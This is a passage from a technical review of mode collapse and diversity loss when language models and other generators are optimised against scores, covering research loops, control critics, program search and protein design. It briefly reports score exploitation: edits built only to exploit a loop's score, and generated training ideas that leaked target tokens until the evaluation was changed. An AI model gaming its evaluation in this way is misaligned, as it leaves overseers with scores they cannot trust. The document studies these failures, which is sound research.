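Surface variety can last while the underlying ideas converge. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied autonomous research loops, in which a language model repeatedly edits the code for an experiment, runs it and keeps the edit if a score improves. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the edits on four tasks, which included pretraining a small language model and teaching another to follow instructions. Each task ran for 300 iterations with at least three random seeds.

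Surface variety was measured as the average number of character changes needed to turn one accepted edit into another, scaled by length, over the last 20 accepted edits. Variety of method was measured as the entropy of edits across nine categories, such as architecture, data and learning-rate schedule.

On the instruction task, surface variety stayed between 0.66 and 0.68. The entropy over categories fell from 1.76 at iteration 30 to 1.18 at iteration 300, so the effective number of categories dropped from 5.8 to 3.3. On the pretraining task, 74% of accepted edits by iteration 200 changed the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser's settings. Many of these edits were tiny, such as lengthening the warm-up from 200 steps to 220.

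The size of the fall in entropy depends on how the researchers draw the categories, but entropy fell in every version that He and colleagues tried. It fell by 0.58 with their original nine categories, by 0.42 with four broad ones, and by 0.79 with 17 narrow ones. It fell by 0.51 with labels from human annotators.

The loop's score also overstated its progress. He and colleagues tested the final code on related tasks that no part of the loop had used, and the gains there were on average only 41% as large as those inside the loop. Some loss is normal when the test changes, so they ran two checks on a second set of tests, also hidden from the model proposing the edits. Twelve edits already known to help kept 93% of their gain, while eight edits designed only to exploit the loop's score kept 11%. Mismatched tests therefore don't fully explain the low figure for the loop.

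He and colleagues then added three components to the loop:

- **Reweighting.** The model proposes several edits at once, and the loop favours categories that are rare among recent accepted edits. At the default setting, an edit's weight is one divided by its category's recent share, so a category with a 5% share gets eight times the weight of one with 40%.
- **Memory.** The loop rejects an edit if its description is too similar to any of the last 200 accepted ones.
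- **Reverting.** Every ten iterations, the loop checks its progress on the second set of tests. If its own score has risen too far ahead, it returns to an earlier version of the code.

The table gives averages over the four tasks. The last column shows how far the number of active clusters of similar edits fell over the run.

| Method | Gain inside the loop, relative to the ordinary loop | Gain on unused tests as a share of gain inside the loop | Fall in active clusters |
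|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 100% | 41% | 68% |
| Reverting only | 95.3% | 62% | 55% |
| Reweighting and memory | 98.6% | 67% | 28% |
| All three | 98.3% | 74% | 21% |

Reverting improved results on the unused tests but did much less to preserve variety, which is consistent with the earlier point that exploitation and collapse are separate failures. Raising the model's sampling temperature did little for either. It made the model sample more freely from its options but did not change which kinds of edit it favoured.

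The ordinary loop and the full method scored about the same on the mathematics problems that the loop itself used for scoring (42.9% and 42.7%), but the full method scored higher on science questions outside the loop (78.3%, against 72.7% for the ordinary loop).

Unlike in the training described so far, the model's parameters never changed in these loops, and the score came from running code rather than from a learned critic. He and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the model's tendency to make familiar edits, to an acceptance rule that favours small and reliable gains, and to a prompt that lists earlier successes for the model to imitate. They did not test whether each abandoned method was still useful. But the broader search gained more on the unused tests, so the ordinary loop had not simply settled on the best methods.

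Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, where they did update the model. Qwen3-8B wrote instructions for turning a passage into training text, and the researchers trained copies of the model on that text and tested them on questions about the passage. They then fine-tuned the original model on its most successful instructions and repeated the process. Average accuracy on the training passages did not reveal that the instructions were becoming more alike. It stayed between 34% and 36% over five iterations, while the similarity among the five instructions in each iteration rose from 0.79 to about 0.92, and many converged on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes.

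### Control critics

All these counts depend on knowing which outputs are good. When true evaluations are too expensive, a control critic can give an early warning. This second critic scores the generator's outputs but is not used to train it. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) used control critics to study how molecule generators go wrong.

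Renz and colleagues split a set of tested molecules into two halves with the same proportion of active ones. They trained the main critic and one control critic on the first half, using different random seeds, and a second control critic on the second half. A gap between the main critic's score and the first control's points to quirks of one particular model, while a gap with the second control can also come from quirks in the data. As the generators optimised the main critic's score, it rose well above both control scores, which levelled off and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues recommend stopping when the control scores stop improving.

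A gap between the two critics' scores can appear even when the generator is not exploiting the first critic. In the earlier example of a critic with random noise, an output scored 4 points above average was really about 2 points above average. A second critic with independent noise would also score it about 2 points above average, so selecting outputs by the first critic's score creates a gap of about 2 points without any training.

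Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, tested this explanation on the same three datasets. They set aside 10% of the molecules before training any critic and expanded this set with close chemical variants. On one dataset, even the set-aside molecules with the highest main scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had control scores below 0.2, so the critics' scores already differed before any generator had optimised anything.

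Langevin and colleagues then calculated the control scores to expect at each main score and compared these with the scores of the generated molecules. The control scores never fell below the expected range. They acknowledge that this does not rule out exploitation. However, the original gap between main and control scores is not enough to establish it. When they repeated the experiment with critics that agreed on ordinary molecules, and started the generators from similar molecules, the gap almost disappeared.

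However, agreement between critics is weak evidence of quality. In the repeated experiment, one of the generators produced molecules that no chemist would want, with repeated rings and long chains containing sulphur. Both critics scored them well because they missed the same flaws.

Control critics also use up data. One of the datasets had only 40 active molecules, so each half contained about 20. If a control critic is used to decide when training stops, it has influenced the result, so the final evaluation needs another source. He et al. did this by using one set of tests to decide when to revert and a different set for the final comparison.

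### A procedure for comparing models

A developer can combine these measures as follows:

1. Choose prompts that training did not use, and give every model the same ones. Include the original model as well as the latest reference policy, because small changes from round to round can add up.
2. Draw the same number of samples from every model at the same temperature. If possible, repeat this at several temperatures, because training can make a model's probabilities sharper in a way that a higher temperature would partly undo.
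3. Judge the outputs with an evaluator that had no role in training or in deciding when to stop, such as a test suite, a laboratory measurement or people. If this is expensive, judge a random sample of the same size from each model.
4. Set the quality threshold before looking at the results, and discard everything below it.
5. Sort the remaining outputs into kinds by a fixed rule, and check whether a finer or coarser rule changes the conclusion.
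6. Count the kinds at several sample sizes and average over prompts. The variation between prompts shows whether a difference such as 12 kinds against 15 could be chance.

The counts for smaller sample sizes require no new sampling. If kind k appears cₖ times among N samples, a random selection of n of them contains on average

Σ [1 − C(N − cₖ, n) / C(N, n)]

kinds, where the sum runs over the kinds and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula cannot show what a larger sample would contain.

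The table combines the three results to compare a trained generator with its reference policy at the same number of samples. If the true value and the number of good kinds both fall, the number of kinds may have fallen only because fewer outputs are good. The share of good pairs that differ in kind shows whether the good outputs have also become more alike.

| Critic's average score | Average true value | Distinct good kinds | Likely explanation |
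|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | More | Broadening |
| Higher | Higher | Same | Better quality with no wider range |
| Higher | Higher | Fewer | Mode collapse onto good outputs |
| Higher | Same or lower | Same or more | Over-optimisation without collapse |
| Higher | Same or lower | Fewer | Over-optimisation, possibly with mode collapse |
| Same | Same | Fewer | Mode collapse that neither average reveals |

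## What happened in design and discovery tasks

When a generator collapses while training against a learned critic, the critic's errors are one possible cause. They cannot be the cause when every score comes from running the program or experiment itself. Four of the five studies below trained a language model on scores of that kind, and the fifth used learned critics.

### Protein-like sequences with exact scores

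In *Generalists vs. Specialists*, Chen, Stanton and colleagues (2025) imitated protein design with artificial scoring functions called Ehrlich functions, which a computer can evaluate exactly and almost instantly, without laboratory tests.

An Ehrlich function scores sequences of a fixed length from 0 to 1. Some sequences are infeasible, much as most strings of amino acids do not fold into a stable protein. The function rules out any sequence that a particular random process, writing one token after another, could never produce. A feasible sequence earns its score by containing motifs, which are short lists of tokens that must appear at set distances from one another. With c motifs, the basic score is

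f(x) = h₁(x) × h₂(x) × … × h_c(x),

where hᵢ(x) is the largest share of motif i's tokens that x contains in the right arrangement.

The main test function takes sequences of 32 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32, and has four motifs of four tokens each. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible sequences. A feasible sequence with three of the four tokens in every motif scores 0.75⁴, or 0.32, and completing one motif raises this to 0.42. A sequence that completes three motifs but has no token of the fourth scores 0.

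The training method, LLOME, has two nested loops. In the outer loop, the exact function scores 2,000 sequences and the researchers train the generator, Pythia 2.8B, on the results. They match each sequence with higher-scoring ones that differ from it in at most about a quarter of their positions, so the generator learns to turn a sequence into a better one. In the inner loop, the generator starts from the best sequences so far and repeatedly proposes improvements, without any scoring. The exact function then scores the 2,000 proposals that the generator considers most probable. The outer loop runs up to ten times, starting with data from a genetic algorithm.

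Chen and colleagues compared three ways of training the generator: imitation of the improved sequences, DPO, and their own method, MargE. MargE uses the size of each improvement, which DPO discards. Its reward r for turning x into y is f(y) − f(x), or 0 if y is no better. The loss is

KL(π ‖ π*) + λ KL(π_ref ‖ π), with π*(y) proportional to exp(r/β).

This target does not include the reference policy, so minimising the first term maximises the average reward plus β times the generator's entropy. The second term, with weight λ, measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. It averages over the reference policy's outputs, so it becomes large if the generator almost stops producing something the reference policy often produces.

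| Training method | Score on the main test function | Unique sequences | Infeasible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Similar to MargE at first, then behind | More than the genetic algorithm | More at first, then fewer |
| DPO | Well below the other two | No improvement | More over the rounds |
| MargE | Found the best possible sequence | More than the genetic algorithm | More at first, then fewer |

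All three methods used exact scores, so a faulty critic cannot explain DPO's failure. Some DPO runs ended early because the generator produced too few unique sequences to start another round. The probabilities of both preferred and rejected sequences fell throughout training, which the DPO loss allows. The share of infeasible sequences rose over the same rounds, and Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the lost probability probably went to infeasible sequences.

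They also tested a version of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, with the same reward and kind of reference term but without MargE's entropy term. It improved for a while, then stalled before reaching the best score. The researchers attribute the stall to REINFORCE optimizing for the single best response, whereas MargE optimizes for a spread of good ones, which later rounds need to continue the search. The result comes from only one test function.

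The generator's probabilities predicted quality moderately well. Selecting candidates by probability often found high-scoring ones but missed the highest-scoring ones. After imitation or MargE training, better sequences generally had higher probabilities, but above a probability of 0.7, more probable sequences tended to be worse. DPO's probabilities ranked its sequences correctly by quality, but its generator produced the fewest sequences outside the range of quality in the training data.

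This ranking acts as a learned critic inside the loop. It determines which candidates are scored but doesn't change the scores. The exact function may never score a good sequence if the generator assigns it a low probability, so the search could narrow even though every score is correct.

LaMBO-2, a specialised diffusion model with about 0.01% as many parameters as the language model, produced more varied sequences than any version of LLOME on the main function, and a larger share of them were feasible. It also scored best on a second function of medium difficulty, though it needed separate tuning for each function. All the methods succeeded on the easiest function, and none made much progress on the hardest.

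### Searching for programs

DPO on real evaluations does not always reduce variety. *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) used it in a search for programs and found more distinct solutions than a search without training. Its method, EvoTune, builds on FunSearch, an evolutionary search in which a frozen language model writes the programs. Each prompt contains two high-scoring programs from earlier in the search and a request for a better one. The search runs every new program on a set of problems and stores the working ones in a database with their scores.

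EvoTune periodically trains the model on pairs of programs written for the same prompt. It splits the working programs into a better half and a worse half, then randomly pairs programs from one half with programs from the other. Programs that failed to run serve as losers in additional pairs. EvoTune removes pairs whose winner scored below a threshold that changes during the search.

Surina and colleagues expected this training to reduce variety and took several precautions. Every training phase restarts from the original model and uses pairs from all stages of the search, including early ones. The penalty strength β is high, and the KL divergence runs in the same direction as MargE's second term. With that direction, the DPO margin becomes

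m = β [ π_ref(y_l) / π(y_l) − π_ref(y_w) / π(y_w) ].

This margin grows much faster than the ordinary one as the loser becomes less likely, because it uses ratios of probabilities rather than their logarithms. At β = 0.1, if the winner's probability has not changed, the margin reaches 2 once the loser's has fallen 21-fold. Ordinary DPO needs a 485-million-fold change in the odds to reach the same margin, as calculated earlier. The push on a pair therefore weakens after a far smaller change in the generator, and a higher β makes it weaken even sooner.

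The researchers tested three small models on bin packing (fitting items into as few bins as possible), the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) and flatpack (covering a grid with blocks). The table shows how far the 50 best programs were from the optimum on new problems, after 22,400 sampled programs. Each entry gives the FunSearch result and then the EvoTune result, averaged over ten runs. Lower is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

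| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Phi 3.5 Mini | Granite 3.1 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 3.77 → 3.21 | 3.19 → 2.80 | 2.97 → 2.82 |
| Travelling salesman | 2.572 → 2.566 | 2.611 → 2.575 | 2.548 → 2.534 |
| Flatpack | 0.148 → 0.126 | 0.131 → 0.121 | 0.118 → 0.113 |

EvoTune reduced the gap by 4% to 15% on bin packing and flatpack, but by less than 2% on the travelling salesman problem. On the problems used during the search, EvoTune's first 16,000 programs did at least as well as FunSearch's 22,400 in eight of the nine cases. This comparison excludes training compute.

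EvoTune also found more unique solutions in all nine cases. Surina and colleagues counted solutions as unique if they had different scores, which is only a rough measure of variety. Two unrelated programs with the same score count as one solution, and changing a single constant can make a program count as new. The database also contains only working programs, so a model that writes fewer broken ones tends to collect more distinct scores even if its ideas are no more varied. The count was still useful because it helped show when training began to overfit. Almost every training run raised the average score, but improving the best programs substantially required careful tuning.

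For bin packing with the Llama model, the usual direction of the KL divergence produced worse top programs and fewer unique scores than the opposite direction, though the top programs still beat FunSearch's. Replacing DPO with imitation of high-scoring programs gave worse results and was more sensitive to the training settings.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Model for Automated Algorithm Design*, studied which programs to pair. They thought that taking winners only from the top of the ranking, as EvoTune's threshold does, would discard useful programs of middling quality, so they sorted all programs by measured score and divided them into equal tiers. They drew winners from every tier except the lowest two, favoring better tiers, and drew each loser from at least two tiers below its winner. With ten tiers and the default setting, about 30% of winners would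 come from the top tier and 3% from the eighth.

They fine-tuned Llama models once with DPO at β = 0.4, on pairs from a database of about 60,000 programs for each task. On a mathematical problem about building large sets of vectors, they drew 1,000 working programs from each version of the 1-billion-parameter model and compared the best 50. The tiered method gave better programs than choosing winners from the top 1%, 5% or 10%, and better programs than always using the single best program as the winner. But the tiered pairs also had larger differences in score, so clearer comparisons may explain the gain just as well as more varied winners do.

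Liu and colleagues measured the quality of the programs but not their variety. When the 1-billion-parameter model worked inside an evolutionary search called EoH, fine-tuning cut the best program's gap from 17.0% to 8.5%, and the gap for the top ten from 19.5% to 8.6%. The top ten were then almost as good as the best one, but they may have been near-copies of it. The fine-tuned model performed about as well as an 8-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned, but it had partly learned from that larger model, which wrote the programs in its training pairs.

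### Research ideas

The clearest case of collapse under real evaluation comes from automated AI research. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed ideas for improving a training program, a second model turned each idea into code, and a cluster of processors ran the experiment. In the post-training environment, the program taught a small model to solve mathematics problems, and the reward was that model's accuracy. In the pre-training environment, the program trained a small language model for 25 minutes, and the reward was one divided by that model's loss on unseen text. Ideas that failed to run got a reward of 0.

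The researchers trained the idea generator, Qwen3-30B, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of outputs for one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each group contained 256 ideas for post-training or 128 for pre-training. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 epochs for post-training ideas, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 epochs for pre-training ideas. The best reward in each epoch fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

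Si and colleagues found that the generator had converged on ideas that were easy to carry out. In the pre-training environment, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end. One swapped a method of rescaling the network's internal values for a similar one, and the other averaged the model's parameters over the course of training. The generator's written reasoning also became much shorter. During the first 20 epochs, ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complex, so training favoured short reasoning and simple ideas.

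The reward scale shows how strong this pressure was. The original pre-training program had a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307. The best idea from a separate search had a loss of 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. An idea that good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to earn a higher average reward than a trivial change that always runs and improves nothing. In the post-training environment, where the original accuracy was 48.0% and the best idea reached 69.4%, the threshold was 69%.

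The rising average is therefore weak evidence that the ideas improved. If every idea generated before training that ran had only matched the original program, an increase from 63% to 80% in the share of ideas that ran would account for the whole rise in reward.

No learned critic scored the results, but the reward was still wrong for some ideas, because a good idea got 0 if the second model could not program it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet successfully ran 84% of its own post-training ideas, while GPT-5 ran only 42% of the same ideas. Real evaluation can also be exploited. During development, some pre-training ideas let the network see the tokens it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to change the evaluation to prevent this.

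The researchers tried three remedies for the collapse: showing the generator earlier results, rewarding longer outputs and penalising similar ideas. None gave clear gains in the first epochs, so they stopped these runs early. An evolutionary search without any training improved the best result. It divided each batch between variants of successful ideas and deliberately new ones, and it found the ideas with a loss of 3.141 and an accuracy of 69.4%. But the search used three models stronger than Qwen3-30B, and two of them stopped improving early. Keeping the model frozen does not guarantee variety either, since the research loops in *Beneath the Diff* narrowed without any training.

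### Proteins with learned critics

In *ProteinZero*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator against learned critics to do inverse folding, which means writing an amino-acid sequence that will fold into a given three-dimensional shape. One critic, ESMFold, predicts the shape of each sequence, and a program measures how well the prediction matches the target. The other critic estimates stability from the generator's own probabilities. It compares the sequence's probability with and without the target shape as input, then compares the result with that for the natural protein. These estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with 342 laboratory measurements of single mutations. Training used them for entire new sequences, where their accuracy is less certain.

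GX-Chen and colleagues tested altered scores in their drug-design task, whereas Wang and colleagues left the critics' scores unchanged and added a separate term to the loss. This term rewards low average similarity between the generator's internal representations of the sequences in each batch. The loss also includes a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen reference policy. Wang and colleagues also measured diversity differently, as the average share of positions at which two designs for the same target differ.

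The table gives results for proteins of up to 150 amino acids. A target counts as a success if its designs, on average, match the target shape closely and are more stable than the natural protein according to FoldX, a physics-based program that was not used in training.

| Training | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5% | 0.281 |
| DPO | 86.4% | 0.274 |
| Several rounds of DPO | 86.9% | 0.266 |
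| ProteinZero with GRPO | 90.1% | 0.306 |
| The same without the diversity term | 90.2% | 0.268 |
| The same without the KL penalty | 86.4% | 0.316 |
| Diversity added to the reward instead of the loss | 78.7% | 0.284 |

In a protein of 100 amino acids, two designs would differ at about 28 positions before training and 31 after it. The diversity term preserved this variety with almost no effect on the success rate. Without it, two designs would differ at about 27 positions after training. Without the KL penalty, diversity was higher than with it, but fewer designs succeeded. Some of that extra variety may be useless, since the diversity figure includes failed designs. Adding diversity to the reward did worse on both diversity and success rate, which the researchers attribute to conflicting training signals.

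The gains do not seem to come from exploiting the critics. The success rate rose from 87.0% before training to 91.6% after when measured with AlphaFold3, a structure predictor used only for checking. But the predictors may share some errors, and nobody made the proteins in a laboratory.

The evidence for broadening is less consistent. The paper's training curves show diversity starting at 0.28 to 0.30 and falling to between 0.13 and 0.18 without the diversity term. With the term, diversity still fell but stayed higher, at 0.20 to 0.26. In the final tests, however, the model trained with the term was more diverse than the original model. Sampling temperature does not explain the conflict, because training used a higher temperature (0.8) than testing (0.15), which would normally make the training samples more varied. Both sets of results indicate that the term slows the loss of diversity, but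 only the final tests indicate that training increased diversity.

The comparison with DPO is also uneven. Wang and colleagues gave DPO the same diversity term and penalty weight, but built its pairs from eight candidates per target, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, while ProteinZero drew 64 candidates at a temperature of 0.8. DPO therefore trained on fewer and probably much more similar sequences, which could explain its lower diversity.

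### Conditions that went with broadening or collapse

| Training run | Source of the scores | Each update started from | Added protection for variety | Change in variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLOME with DPO | Exact function | Latest generator | None | No gain, and some runs ran out of unique sequences |
| LLOME with MargE | Exact function | Latest generator | Entropy and the opposite KL direction | More unique sequences than the genetic algorithm |
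| EvoTune | Running the programs | Original model | Opposite KL direction, high β, pairs from all stages | More distinct scores than search without training |
| Research ideas with GRPO | Running the experiments | Latest generator | None in the main runs | Two ideas grew from 40% to 93% of proposals |
| ProteinZero with GRPO | Two learned critics | Latest generator | Diversity term and KL penalty | Higher in the final tests, lower during training |

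Accurate scores did not prevent collapse. DPO appears in both a successful and a failed run, so using DPO does not by itself determine the outcome. The runs that kept or increased variety all added some measure to protect it, but most combined several, so EvoTune's restarts, for example, could matter more than its KL direction. The best evidence comes from the experiments on KL direction in EvoTune and the diversity term in ProteinZero, because each changed only one thing.

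The sizes of these effects are not comparable, because the studies measured variety over different sets of outputs. EvoTune's count covers every working program found during the search, so it can keep rising even if the latest generator has become narrower. Si and colleagues counted repeated ideas within a single batch. They also used one fixed prompt for each environment, while EvoTune's prompts changed as the search found new programs. Changing the prompts can make outputs more varied even if the generator stays the same.

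The studies also don't show how much a learned critic adds to the risk of collapse, because ProteinZero is the only one of the five with learned critics, and it also differs from the others in its task, model and training method. A direct test would train the same generator twice on an Ehrlich function, once with the exact scores and once with a critic fitted to a sample of them.

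## Changes to training that keep the distribution broad

The generator of research ideas collapsed even though real experiments scored its ideas, so accurate scores are not enough to keep a generator broad. A developer can also change the reward, the penalty for leaving the reference policy, or the examples the generator learns from. The earlier example with four candidates helps compare these changes. The reference policy produces A 60% of the time, B 25%, C 10% and D 5%. The critic gives A a score of 0, B and C a score of 1, and D a score of 1.2.

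### Equal probability above a threshold

Two outputs with different scores and reference probabilities are equally likely in the target distribution at only one value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues keep β fixed and adjust the scores until all the good outputs balance. For each batch of samples, their method works as follows:

1. Set a threshold τ, above which an output counts as good.
2. Among the good outputs in the batch, choose the one that the reference policy produces most often. This is the anchor, z.
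3. Replace the score of every good output y by r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
4. Leave all other scores alone and train as usual.

The new score gives rare outputs a bonus that exactly offsets their lower reference probability, so every good output has the same weight in the target, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β), where z is the anchor. In the example, with τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the anchor is B. C's score rises from 1 to 1.09, D's falls from 1.2 to 1.16, and the target gives B, C and D a third each. If all three are good, four samples contain an average of 2.41 distinct good candidates, up from 2.21 with the original scores. At β = 0.02, the three still get equal shares, whereas the ordinary target is almost entirely D.

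Mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA) adds almost no computation, because the KL penalty already requires the reference probabilities. The bonuses can be tiny. At β = 0.001, an output e²⁰ times rarer than the anchor under the reference model gets only 0.02 extra points. But the developer must choose the score threshold τ. For open-ended tasks, GX-Chen and colleagues set it at an upper percentile of the sampled scores, so some outputs pass even when the whole batch is poor.

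In their simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to give a random integer, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. In all but one of the runs with ordinary rewards, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. In many runs with anchored rewards, the model gave the two answers almost equally often and still learned the format.

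In a second test, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts against a learned critic. They then sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set and scored them with a different critic. GRPO and RLOO in the table are ordinary reinforcement-learning methods, and MARA modifies RLOO.

| Training | Score from the training critic | Score from the other critic | Variety of wording | Embedding distance | Distinct answers out of ten |
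|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL direction | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, opposite KL direction | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the last row stands out. It also has the highest score from the other critic, although its training score is slightly below RLOO's. That is a good sign, because a generator exploiting the training critic would tend to have a higher training score and a lower score from the other critic.

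The gains in drug design were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues applied anchored rewards to the molecule generator REINVENT, allowing it 10,000 evaluations by simulation and other software. In the main comparison, the number of unique molecules scoring at least 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on a harder one. The researchers also tested three settings for how heavily REINVENT weights the reward. Across these settings, two tasks and two score thresholds, REINVENT found more molecules with anchored rewards in nine of twelve comparisons and fewer in the other three, all at the middle weight.

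### Dividing the reward by frequency

The runs that always answered 1 were narrower than their target distribution. Answers 1 and 2 earned the same reward, so the target would have kept them in the same proportions as the original model. Unless the original model almost never answered 2, training itself must have removed that answer.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation. As described earlier, gradient ascent changes an outcome's logit in proportion to its probability p times its advantage a, which is its reward minus the average. The odds between outcomes i and j therefore change according to

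d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Two outcomes with equal rewards have equal advantages, but the more probable one gains probability faster. Suppose two correct answers with equal rewards start at 30% and 10%, and a wrong answer starts at 60%. When the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the correct answers are at about 95% and 4% according to the equation, so their ratio has grown from 3 to 24.

The paper overstates its case in calling such collapse "inevitable" whatever the regularisation. With equal rewards, the drift slows as the errors disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero. In the example, reaching a ratio of 240 would take roughly 90 times as long as reaching 24. A KL penalty also changes the objective and eventually pulls the ratio back to 3, but this pull can be very weak. At β = 0.001 and a ratio of 24, the penalty favours the rarer answer by only 0.002 points, so a real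 run may well end before it has any effect.

The proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which training treats as a constant. The logits then change according to

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rₖ,

which is zero when each outcome's probability is its share of the total reward. The two correct answers would end at 50% each. In the four-candidate example without a KL penalty, B and C would get 31% each and D 38%, so D's small lead in score would give it only a small lead in probability.

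The method estimates each probability from a group of samples. Suppose 16 correct programs consist of 12 quicksorts, three merge sorts and one heapsort. Dividing a reward of 1 by each kind's share gives 1.33 per quicksort, 5.33 per merge sort and 16 for the heapsort, so the rewards for each kind total 16. A floor on the estimated share prevents very large rewards. With a floor of 0.2, each merge sort and the heapsort would get 5.

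The researchers tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, all known in advance. They trained Gemma-3 4B with a reward of 1 for any valid solution, then measured the share of all valid solutions that the trained model produced.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures from a top view | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
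| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, averaged over five seeds, but they depend on the settings. On causal graphs, groups of 4 samples recovered only 17.6% of the solutions. With groups of 32, the result ranged from 25.6% to 35.3% depending on the floor. The 43.9% in the table is the best result from the fifteen combinations the researchers tried.

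The method also had large reported gains in drug design. On one task, it found 7,371 unique molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT. The scaling may not be responsible for this difference, because the method also replaced REINVENT's learning rule with GRPO, and the comparison did not include plain GRPO.

Two requirements make the method harder to use with a learned critic and free text. First, the developer needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same outcome. If all 16 samples count as different, each has an estimated probability of 1/16, and the scaling multiplies every reward by 16 without favouring any sample. Second, the scores need a meaningful zero, which those from a critic trained on comparisons lack. Adding 10 to all the critic's scores would leave its predictions unchanged but raise A's share in the example from 0% to 23%, because A's score would then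 be 10 out of a total of 43.2.

### The direction of the KL penalty

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence. MargE and EvoTune instead used the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). It penalises a generator for dropping outputs that the reference policy often produces, so one might expect it to preserve variety better.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters less than β, the scores and the reference probabilities. They derive the target distribution for a forward penalty,

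π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Two outputs with equal scores keep their reference proportions, just as they do under a reverse penalty. The next table applies both formulas to the four candidates, with B, C and D all good.

| β | Direction | A | B | C | D | Distinct good candidates expected in four samples |
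|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse | 34.9% | 39.6% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 1.70 |
| 1 | Forward | 36.1% | 37.9% | 15.1% | 10.9% | 1.70 |
| 0.1 | Reverse | under 0.01% | 34.7% | 13.9% | 51.3% | 2.21 |
| 0.1 | Forward | 5.0% | 12.1% | 4.8% | 78.1% | 1.58 |
| 0.02 | Reverse | almost 0 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 99.97% | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | Forward | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 95.5% | 1.14 |

The forward penalty keeps some probability on every candidate, including the bad one, but it does not reliably produce a broader target distribution. At β = 0.1, it puts more probability on D than the reverse penalty does.

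Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report much better coverage with a forward penalty in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, using an automatic check of the results. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each prompt. If at least six were correct, they used the prompt only for the forward penalty, which here amounts to imitating a stored correct answer from the original model. On the remaining prompts, they trained the model on the reward alone.

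The table gives the share of problems on which at least one of several samples was correct. Bird is the training dataset, and Spider is a different SQL dataset. The mathematics column averages six tests taken after SQL training.

| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, 16 samples | Spider, 16 samples | Mathematics, 8 to 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
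| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward penalty on solved prompts | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

The two penalties performed equally well on Bird, but the forward penalty did better on tasks outside the training data, where it prevented much of the forgetting. Li and colleagues also built a model that solved SQL problems in five distinct styles. After training with the reverse penalty, most of its outputs used a single style, while training with the forward penalty preserved more of the styles.

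Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on mathematics in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a method that penalizes each token for the divergence of later tokens as well as its own. When both directions used the same type of KL estimate, the model trained with the reverse penalty solved more problems within 16 samples on five of six tests. On MATH500, for example, it solved 84.8%, compared with 75.6% for the model trained with the forward penalty. They suspect that the forward penalty kept the model's entropy higher than mathematics requires.

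Both groups trained on mathematics and counted problems solved within several samples, so neither the task nor the measure can explain the disagreement. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 70.4% with the forward penalty and 68.0% with the reverse penalty.

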